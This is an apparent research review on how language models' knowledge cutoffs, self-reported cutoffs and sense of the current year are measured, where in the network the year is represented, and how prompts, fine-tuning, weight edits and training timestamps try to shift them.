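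Thinning coverage would explain GPT-5's slow decline. Gemini 3 Pro's scores show that a model can answer well until about two months before its documented cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to recall very little from about the last five months of its training data. Anthropic's documentation lists a similar gap for a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025.

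### Knowledge from after the documented cutoff

A documented cutoff that is too early harms a backtest more than one that is too late, because if the date is too early, the training data may include the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may refer only to pretraining, while user feedback used in post-training can add some newer information.

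The paper's example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose documented and self-reported cutoff is October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no information about a meeting. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that they met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, after the documented cutoff. The researchers concede that the answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

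LLMLagBench could easily have missed such knowledge, because GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after its change point, and a refusal gets the same score whether or not the model had learned the fact.

The leaderboard contains stronger examples that do not depend on a single question. Grok 3's documented cutoff is November 2024, but it scored 1.03 on events from December 2024, compared with an average of 0.06 for 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo's documented cutoff is September 2021, but it averaged about 0.96 on events from the following six months, compared with 0.12 for 2023. These differences are too large to be luck. GPT-3.5 Turbo's documented and self-reported cutoffs agree, but both are about half a year too early.

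A system prompt can also give a model facts from after its cutoff. *Pitfalls* cites a report that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump took office in January 2025. *Pitfalls* recommends leaving a margin of a few months after the documented cutoff, but this is becoming harder because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs.

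### What models claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a forecaster can avoid these problems by asking the model, fact by fact, what it already knows. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from January 1999 to September 2026: monthly economic indicators, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve. It uses each figure as first published, so that a later revision can't count as the right answer.

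Each fact appears in four multiple-choice prompts, which makes 8,904 prompts per model:

1. The model picks the correct value, for example of US inflation in June 2023.
2. It recalls the value, and each value on offer appears once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing.
3. It predicts the value, again with a choice between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it.
4. It makes the same prediction after an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before.

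Many figures barely change from month to month, so a model can often be right by repeating an old value. Qian and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only on numerical facts where repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Interest rates stay unchanged in 78% of months, so for these the researchers average the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged rates. This leaves 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

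They class four of the models they tested as frontier models. The table shows each one's accuracy on the first prompt, how often it claimed knowledge on the second, and its accuracy on the facts it claimed to know and on those it denied knowing.

| Model | Accuracy | Facts it claims to know | Accuracy, claimed | Accuracy, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
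| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

All four models were more accurate on the facts they claimed to know than on the rest, even when Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period. But a denial from GPT-5 is a poor sign that it can't answer correctly. It was right on 61% of the facts it denied knowing, a figure that combines 75% for facts from before the end of its measured knowledge with 33% for later ones.

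GPT-5, for instance, said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct figure of $55.51. The gap is widest for share prices, with 59% accuracy but claims of knowledge for only 5%. Some of these denials may be reasonable, since a model with a vague trace of a price can recognise it among four options without being able to produce it, and GPT-5 was still wrong on a quarter of the older facts it denied knowing. But even a vague trace is enough to spoil the forecast in a backtest.

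The instruction to assume an earlier date had a similar effect. It cut the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama also nearly stopped making such claims without losing accuracy, though DeepSeek made them more often. The instruction changed how the models described their answers, but they still answered from stored facts.

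Qian and colleagues also found the quarter in which each model's accuracy falls below the midpoint between its 2015 to 2020 level and chance. They did the same for the quarter in which each model's claims of knowledge fall below half their earlier rate.

| Model | Knowledge lasts until | Claims last until | Self-reported cutoff | Documented cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
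| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's four dates nearly coincide, and they fit its decline on LLMLagBench. Llama 3.3's financial knowledge ends more than two years before September 2023, the change point Pęzik and colleagues found for general news. Both dates can be right, since a model's effective cutoff depends on the subject. The exact quarters depend partly on the threshold. With a lower threshold, Llama's knowledge still ended six or seven quarters before its claims did, but GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six.

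The self-reported dates in this table are within a month of the documented ones wherever both exist. Although the LLMLagBench results look much worse, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave their documented dates there too. GPT-5 is the only new case, and one model isn't enough to show that self-reports have improved.

### Why self-reported cutoffs tend to be early

Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff is one proposed explanation for why models name a date that is too early. It would have this effect if a model's answer reflects how much of its training data covers each period. The monthly scores and the old pages in web crawls are good evidence that coverage thins, but thinning can't explain the largest errors. Grok 3 reported a cutoff of October 2023, yet its scores stayed around 1.6 for the next thirteen months. Thin coverage could plausibly move an answer by a few months, but no study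 here tests whether it does.

Another explanation is that models repeat dates from text about older models. A model's training data ends before its release, so the data rarely contains a statement of that model's own cutoff. It may contain many statements of older models' cutoffs, in articles and in the output of other assistants. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was trained partly on synthetic data generated by other models. Repeating older dates would explain why the errors in LLMLagBench's comparison all go in one direction.

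Training on text from other assistants would also explain why unrelated models give the same cutoff months. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral's Ministral 8B and xAI's Grok 3 all reported October 2023, the documented cutoff of GPT-4o, although their last change points range from January 2023 to December 2024. OpenChat 3.5 and both GPT-OSS models reported September 2021, the documented cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Researchers could test the explanation by training the same model with and without text from other assistants and asking both versions for their cutoff.

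Developers can also give a model a cutoff date in post-training or in the system prompt, which is the most likely reason for the exact matches. Llama 3.3 gives Meta's date of December 2023 in both studies, although its knowledge of news and its knowledge of finance both end earlier, so it can't be inferring the date from that knowledge.

GPT-OSS-120B reported a cutoff date almost three years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model very cautious about its knowledge, but its other answers don't fit that explanation well. It refused only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, which it knew little about, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95%. Whatever causes the early date evidently doesn't determine how the model answers questions about later events. The date a model gives for its cutoff may be just as unrelated to the year it assumes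 elsewhere, for instance when it chooses a verb tense.

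## Which year a model treats as the present

A model can treat a year as the present without naming it. For example, when it continues a sentence that begins "In 2024 there", the choice between "was" and "will" depends on whether 2024 is over. Van Adrichem and colleagues built one test on this choice and another on direct questions about the year. In the OLMo 2 models, the two tests give nearly the same year after post-training, but the answers come from different training data and apparently from different computations.

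### A year inferred from verb tense

The first test prompts the model with "In [year] there" and records the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events, as in "In 2025 there is an election". The associative current year is the first tested year for which the combined probability of the present and future forms is higher than that of the past forms.

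These invented probabilities show the calculation:

| Year | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2023 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

This model's associative current year is 2023. The remaining 7% or 8% of the probability in each row belongs to other words. Ignoring them loses little, because the five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average for the years 1950 to 2050 in all 13 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested.

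A model can learn this pattern because people write about a year differently once it has passed. Until 2023, they write "In 2023 there will be", and later they write "In 2023 there were". If the training text stops in December 2023, it contains the forecasts but very few of the retrospectives.

A finer version of the test uses "In [year] [month] there" and returns a month.

### Comparison with documented cutoffs

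Van Adrichem and colleagues compared both versions with the documented cutoffs and with the perplexity method, which finds the monthly version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best.

| Base model | Documented cutoff | Associative year | Month version | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 | March 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 | March 2020 |
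| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 | March 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
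| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |

The mean error is 0.85 years for the associative year, 0.75 years for the month version and 2.71 years for perplexity. Nearly all of the associative year's advantage over perplexity comes from the newer models. For the five models whose data ends in 2020, perplexity is off by an average of 6 months and the associative year by about 5 months. For the other eight, perplexity is off by 4.1 years and the associative year by 1.1 years. The old Wikipedia copies in newer web crawls pull the perplexity estimate back by years but probably have less effect on verb tense, since an old page about 2016 gives a model no reason to use the future tense for 2022.

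OLMo 2 7B accounts for more than half of the total error in the month version. Its result is 61 months too late, although its associative year is only one year off. Without this model, the mean error would be under 5 months. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't explain the outlier. The prompt's unusual word order, as in "In 2023 May there", may have contributed, but the other models handled it.

The associative year matches the year of the documented cutoff in four models, is earlier in eight and is later only in OLMo 2 7B. Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff would produce this lean towards earlier years. If the data contains little text from 2023, it also contains few sentences that look back on 2022, and forecasts for 2022 can outnumber them.

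The thirteen models also provide fewer than thirteen independent tests, because three are Pythia models, three are from the Llama 3 series and two are OLMo 2 models, and all the cutoffs fall either in September 2020 or in 2023. The test clearly separates those two groups, but among the models with a 2023 cutoff, the associative year ranges from 2021 to 2024. For a base model of unknown origin, the associative year is therefore a rough guide to the cutoff, with a margin of about two years.

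### Other wordings and other clues

If the result depended on the exact words "In [year] there", it would be weak evidence that a model treats some year as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically". Many more verbs can follow these, so they used a dictionary list to total the probabilities of past forms and of present forms, leaving out verbs such as "hit" whose two forms are identical. The shift from past to present tense remained.

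Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and the same sentence with "is". For these, they scored the whole sentence. Both versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply at the cutoff. They count this as support, but it is weaker support than the other wordings provide, because the score includes the probability of the year itself, and a model gives a low probability to any year that its training text seldom mentions, whatever the tense.

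Two tests based on facts did not identify the year a model treats as the present. In the first, the prompt named one of 29 events dated from 2010 to 2028 instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for events years after their training data. The models may not know the dates of these later events, or "During the …, there" may occur mostly in accounts of finished events.

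The second test asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a present between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. After supervised fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and 25% of their responses were current.

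Llama 2 also tends to give older answers. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked models these questions without mentioning a date and compared each model's answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its pretraining data runs to September 2022. The answers were also scattered over many years, which is why Zhao and colleagues describe pretrained models as having a chaotic sense of time.

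The year implied by the facts a model gives can be several years earlier than the year implied by the tenses it uses. This is because the training data that names a new champion or minister also includes older pages naming their predecessors, whereas the tense that goes with 2022 depends mainly on sentences about 2022. No study has run both tests on Llama 2, so the size of the gap in a single model is known only for OLMo 2.

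### How OLMo 2 acquires its associative year

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 2's training data and intermediate versions of the models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could track the associative year through training and compare it with that data.

Van Adrichem and colleagues built two counting models. The first counts how often each of the five verbs directly follows "In [year] there". The second counts how often a verb and "in [year]" occur anywhere in the same sentence. Both add one to every count, so that a year the data never mentions still has a defined probability. They then applied the definition of the associative year to the counts.

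During the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, the associative year was 2021 for OLMo 2 1B and 2022 for the 7B model. After the second stage, on a smaller curated collection, these rose to 2023 and 2024. The year indicated by the counts also rose, from 2020 to 2024 for the exact phrase and from 2017 to 2023 for whole sentences. The models' associative year stayed nearly constant within each stage, and post-training changed it little.

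Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared the probabilities for each year, not only the year of the switch. They used cross-entropy, which is lower when one distribution predicts another better. The cross-entropy between the language models and the exact-phrase counts was 0.34 to 0.36. A baseline that used the same overall mixture of tenses for every year did worse by 0.12 to 0.40.

The agreement is good evidence that the associative year comes from the pretraining text, but not proof, since the two training stages differ in more than verb tenses. The agreement also explains why the test can miss a cutoff. After the first stage, the 1B model's associative year was 2021, two years before the finished model's documented cutoff. It reached 2023 only because the developers continued training on a second collection with a different balance of years and tenses. A model without such a stage might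 well have stayed at 2021.

### The year a model gives when asked

The second test uses ten differently worded prompts to get the model to state the current year. Base models receive openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is", and post-trained models receive questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" or a request for a story that starts with the current year. The software always picks the most likely next token. The declarative current year is the average of the resulting years, rounded to a whole number.

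The table shows OLMo 2 at the same stages. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the prompts, and confidence is the average probability the model gave to the year it produced.

| Stage | Most frequent year in the data | Declarative year, 1B | Confidence, 1B | Declarative year, 7B | Confidence, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first stage | 2008 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4.3% | 2016 ± 3.7 | 5.0% |
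| Pretraining, second stage | 2010 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model hardly has a stable declarative year. The average across prompts is 2011, but the standard deviation is 15 years, and there may be no prompt that produced 2011 itself. This spread isn't surprising in a base model, since "Today, the year is" could open a blog post from 2009 or a story set in the future. In the tense test, however, the same 1B model had already settled on 2023.

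After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers 2023 to every prompt, and later post-training steps change this very little. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered two possible causes. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer a question about the year instead of continuing a document, and it adds new text in which 2023 is the year that appears most often.

### Fine-tuning without years or with shifted years

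To separate the two causes, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on several versions of the same data. The control model, trained on the unchanged data, gave 2023 for every prompt with a confidence of 47.5%.

The first experiment removed every training example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 for all nine prompts that produced a year, with a confidence of 19%. So learning to follow instructions is enough to make the answers agree, but not to produce 2023 or make the model as confident as the control.

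The experiment doesn't show where 2021 came from. Deleting numbers leaves the names of politicians and products, so the remaining examples may still have hinted at a date. The pretraining text may also contain many answers from earlier assistants with a September 2021 cutoff, which would fit with other models repeating older cutoff dates.

For the second experiment they kept all the examples and added a constant to every four-digit number. They trained eight models, with shifts from −35 to +200 years. If the years in the fine-tuning data determine the answer, a shift of +200 should move it from 2023 to 2223, and it did. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth gave 2030 instead of 2029. (The associative year followed much less reliably.)

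This is strong causal evidence, because the models differ only in the numbers in their fine-tuning data, and a model could hardly have learned from pretraining that the year is 2223. Van Adrichem and colleagues attribute the answer to how often each year occurs in the data. But the shift also changed any example that directly states the current date, and a few such statements might matter more than thousands of incidental mentions. Removing only those statements would distinguish the two explanations.

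### One direction for year and tense

The associative year has a fairly simple internal basis, at least in OLMo 2 7B. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in the activations that carries the information about a year needed to choose a tense. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm learns which direction to patch.

Each trial uses two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2030, there". The researchers take the activation at the same token and layer in both runs, and replace only the component along the direction:

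h′ = h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁) v

Here h₁ is the activation from the first prompt, h₂ is the activation from the second, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The part of h₁ perpendicular to v stays the same. The remaining layers then finish the first prompt. If v carries the relevant information, the model should now continue "In 1960, there" with a present or future verb. Training adjusts v to make this happen as often as possible, and the score is the share of new pairs where it does.

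The years ran from 1000 to 4000, with about 20,000 pairs for training and 1,024 for evaluation. In 86% of the pairs the two years required different tenses, so an intervention that changes nothing would score 14%. The search found directions controlling the tense in layers 4 to 22 at the last token of the year, which is the first position where the model has the complete year.

Several controls test what this direction carries.

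- **A random direction** scored 14% in every layer, the same as no intervention.
- **A model with random weights** scored 0% even with a learned direction. This control is less informative, because such a model probably doesn't predict verbs in the first place.
- **Words that aren't years**, as in "In Amsterdam there", supplied the second activation in another test. The score was near zero in most layers but between 39% and 46% in layers 16, 18 and 22, so the direction isn't entirely specific to years there.
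- **Numbers in arithmetic**, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789 is", worked as well as years in the early layers. The score was 100% in layer 4, 72% in layer 16 and 35% in layer 22.
- **Capital letters**, as in "IN 1960 THERE", lowered the score to between 39% and 74% in these layers.

The arithmetic results suggest that in the early layers, the direction encodes information about a four-digit number regardless of its role in the sentence, and that later layers increasingly distinguish years from ordinary numbers.

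A direction that controls tense may record only whether a year is past, rather than the year itself. The test has only two outcomes, so either kind of direction would pass it just as easily. Most years between 1000 and 4000 are centuries away from the switch in tense, so a high score on them gives little information about how the model separates 2021 from 2025. One direction may be enough here because every past year calls for the same tense. A shared offset failed to explain how a year selects Ronaldo's club, perhaps because the right club also depends on the player.

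To find where the model computes the tense, Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a second experiment with 35 past and 35 future years. They set the output of the attention or MLP parts to zero, at one token and in five neighbouring layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year or in late layers at the last word of the prompt. The model therefore seems to process the year at the year's own position and then move the result to the last word, where it predicts the verb. Models recall facts about people in a similar way. For future years, the result depended more on the token that holds the final digit.

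### No consistent pathway for the stated year

For the declarative year, van Adrichem and colleagues used the same zeroing method with four types of prompt: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". They wrote ten versions of each and put two examples before each prompt so that the model would answer with a year. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's preference for the first digits of the year, such as "202", over those of other decades.

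The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Attention heads tend to attend to the first token by default, so removing its contents disrupts the model generally. The other important positions and layers were fairly stable across the ten versions of a prompt type but differed between types. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the declarative year has no consistent pathway and doesn't share the pathway for tense.

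The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The tense prompts contain a year for the model to process, and the direct questions do not, so the model has to produce the year in some other way. It is harder to judge whether it has a single way of doing so. The experiment used OLMo 2 7B, apparently the base version, which states different years for different prompts anyway. A stable pathway might appear only after fine-tuning has made the answers agree. The researchers also didn't run the search for a single direction on this task, and zeroing whole parts of the model can miss information stored in several places.

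### A reference year from similarity ratings

Another way to look for a model's present is to test which years it distinguishes most finely. In *The Other Mind*, Li and colleagues had 12 post-trained models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test draws on the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which people notice a given difference less as the quantities grow. If a model measures years by their distance from some present, it should rate 2010 and 2020 as less alike than 1610 and 1620.

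They turned each rating into a distance by subtracting it from 1, and tested how well three formulas predicted it. Two of them, the difference between the logarithms of the years and the distance centred on 2025, are the ones their probes used. The other is the number of digits that have to change, which is four between 1999 and 2000. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, the centred distance is

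| log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. As a control, the models rated the same pairs with the word "number" in the prompt instead of "year".

The table gives the R² of two of the formulas for the five models in which Li and colleagues, using a separate method, found a relatively clear reference year.

| Model | Numbers, logarithm | Numbers, centred on 2025 | Years, logarithm | Years, centred on 2025 | Estimated reference year |
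|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 2010 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 2011 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 2012 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 2024 |

For Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the plain logarithm fits ratings of numbers best and the formula centred on 2025 fits ratings of years best, as the hypothesis predicts. GPT-4o's results are a problem for the hypothesis, because the centred formula also fits its ratings of plain numbers slightly better than the logarithm does. The centred formula fits years best in six of the twelve models by Li and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it does so in most. In one of those six, its R² is only 0.04.

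Li and colleagues fixed the centre at 2025, so, as with the probes, these fits can't show that the models use that year. They fixed it because leaving it free gave results they couldn't interpret. The formula is also poorly suited to finding the centre. It has no value for 2025 itself, and it gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of 0, as if they were the same year, while 2023 and 2024 are 0.69 apart.

Li and colleagues also use a separate method that doesn't assume a centre. They move a five-year window along the timeline and find where neighbouring years receive the lowest similarity. The estimates range from 2010 to 2024, and they caution that other influences affect these estimates.

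The estimate of 2010 is unlikely to be the year Llama 3.1 70B treats as the present. Its documented cutoff is December 2023, and the base version of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B has an associative year of 2022. A simpler explanation is that the window picks out the years the training text describes in most detail. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, the most frequent years are 2008 and 2010, close to three of the five estimates. Llama, Gemini and Qwen trained on other data, which may plausibly have a similar distribution of years.

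Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the models rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years. They attribute it to the small amount of text about distinct future events. Three embedding models, which don't produce ratings, showed the same high similarity among future years. The ratings may therefore reflect how much people have written about each year, as well as or instead of a reference point in the present.

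### Neurons that respond to years

Li and colleagues also searched the ten open models for neurons that respond to years. They gave each model the same digits after the words "Year" and "Number". A neuron qualified if it was more active after "Year" for over 95% of the thousand values, with an average difference of more than two standard deviations. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the MLP neurons qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers.

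They then averaged the activity of the 1,000 neurons with the largest differences. In several models, most clearly Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, this average was lowest at one year and rose for years further from it in either direction. In layer 71 of the Qwen model, the logarithm of a past year's distance from 2025 predicted the neurons' activity with an R² of 0.76.

That figure comes from the best layer, again with a centre fixed in advance. The selection also favours neurons that respond to the word "Year", although this can't explain why their activity varies between years. Li and colleagues didn't switch the neurons off or change their values, so it is unknown whether the neurons affect the ratings, let alone the tense of a verb or the answer to a question about the date.

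### Ratings when the prompt supplies a present

In all of these tests, the model had to supply the current year itself. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, instead stated the year in the prompt. They took histories of organisations and people from Wikipedia, replaced the names with placeholders, and added a line such as "Current time: 1905". Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated how close an event was to that time.

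The ratings were highest for events at the stated time and fell on both sides, more steeply towards the future. Beyond 50 years, the ratings from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini became erratic and sometimes placed distant events close to the present. The prompt can therefore move the centre of a model's ratings. But Zhang and Rayz explicitly asked how close each event was to the stated time, so a model could produce the peak by comparing two dates, without treating 1905 as the present when it chooses a verb or states who holds an office.

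## Attempts to change a model's present year or knowledge cutoff

A method for changing a model's present year or knowledge cutoff can achieve one aim and fail at others. A chatbot developer who wants the model to know today's date only has to supply that date. A historian may want the same model to write as people did in 1905, which requires both its wording and its facts to fit that year. A financial researcher may want it to forecast 2020 without using what it has read about the pandemic, even though its parameters still hold that knowledge.

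### A year in the system prompt

The simplest method is to state the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo 2 1B the system prompt "The current year is" followed by a target year, for every year from 1900 to 2250. They measured the year the model gives when asked (the declarative year) and the year at which its verb tense switches (the associative year). They compared a version with ordinary fine-tuning to one fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023".

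| Result | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a dated system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative year matches the target | 50.7% | 94.6% |
| Average error of the declarative year | 6.82 years | 0.45 years |
| Associative year matches the target | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The dated prompts in training all named 2023, yet the model learned to repeat whatever year the prompt gives. Its verb tense hardly changed with that year. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target and matched the target only six times (1.7%). A model that ignored the prompt would still match once, when the target happened to be its own year.

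Ten more models show that neither result is universal.

| Model | Declarative year matches | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
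| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Prompting often fails even for the declarative year, and larger models don't always do better, as the two largest Gemma models show. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, because the declarative year is an average over ten prompts. If a model answers 1950 nine times and 2024 once, the average is 1957 and the target counts as missed.

Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B repeat every target year when prompted but almost never adjust their tense. Qwen 3.5 27B matches the exact year for more than half of the targets. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to shift the associative year across model families, which fairly describes the two smaller models but is too strong for the 27B model.

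### Shifted fine-tuning and edited weights

Changing a model's parameters might work where a prompt fails. Van Adrichem and colleagues had already fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo 2 1B on data with shifted years, which moved the declarative year almost perfectly. They also edited the fine-tuned model's weights, using two methods that make a small change to its MLP layers. For the declarative year, they used ROME, which rewrites a single fact, to edit how the model continues "The current year is". For the associative year, they used MEMIT, which rewrites many associations at once, and trained it on openings such as "During 1995 she" followed by the tense that fits the target year.

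The edit aimed at the declarative year hit all eight targets. The table shows the other results.

| Target | Associative year, shifted fine-tuning | Associative year, declarative edit | Associative year, tense edit | Declarative year, tense edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 | 2023 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 | 2023 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 | 2022 |
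| 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 | 2023 |
| 2041 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 | 2023 |
| 2058 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 | 2023 |
| 2223 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 | 2022 |

Each edit changes the year it targets and leaves the other year near 2022. Shifted fine-tuning can move the associative year forward by up to about 30 years, but apparently not backward. The associative year matches the target exactly only when the target is 2029.

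The year of the switch can mislead, however, because it says nothing about the tense a model prefers elsewhere on the timeline. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore also report a cross-entropy over the whole range:

cross-entropy = −(1/351) × sum of log p(correct tense)

The correct tense is past for years before the target year and present or future from the target year on. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always gave both options equal probability would score 0.69. The model shifted to 2029 scored 0.81 and the one shifted to 2041 scored 1.24, so both did worse than an even guess, even though they switched tenses at about the right year.

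By contrast, the associative year understates the change in the model shifted to 2223, because it records only the first switch in tense. That model's associative year is 2022, but its cross-entropy is 0.31. If it had preferred the present or future for all 201 years from 2022 to 2222, those years alone would have brought the average to at least 0.40, so it must have returned to the past tense for some of them. The same argument applies to the model with ordinary fine-tuning when its system prompt names 2223, where the cross-entropy is 0.30. Prompts and fine-tuning therefore affect tense somewhat more than the match rates suggest, but they don't give the model a coherent new present.

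The tense edit scored 0.10 or less for every target, by far the best result. But its training covered 80% of the years between the old and new present, each paired with the desired tense. The edit may have changed many separate associations between years and verbs instead of one stored date. That would also explain why the declarative year did not change.

### Training with timestamps

Reasoning from another year involves verb tense, but a user who asks about 2011 mostly wants the facts of 2011. The earliest attempts to provide them changed the training data, which normally includes sentences like "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" without showing which came first. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) proposed putting the publication year in front of each training example, as in "year: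 2014".

"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" continued training T5, a model that fills in missing words, on a million news articles per year from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained with the year prefixed to each article, and another on the same articles without the prefix. A third approach trained nine separate models, one on each year. The table gives F1 on TempLAMA, a set of facts that change over time built for the study, and perplexity on news.

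| Training | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Year prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The prefix gives the best result in every column, but the gains are modest and come partly from avoiding the most famous answer. For example, when asked who led the British government in 2011, the undated model answered Theresa May, while the dated model correctly answered David Cameron.

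None of the models predicted facts that changed after 2018. The advantage in 2019–20 comes from keeping answers that were still true. But the dated model lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before, which is sensible because a footballer's club is more likely to change than a landmark's location.

Timestamps also reduced the training needed to update a model. Dhingra and colleagues continued training on an equal mixture of 2019 articles and older ones. After 10,000 steps, the model with timestamps matched one retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps. The model without timestamps also learned the new facts, but lost more of the old ones.

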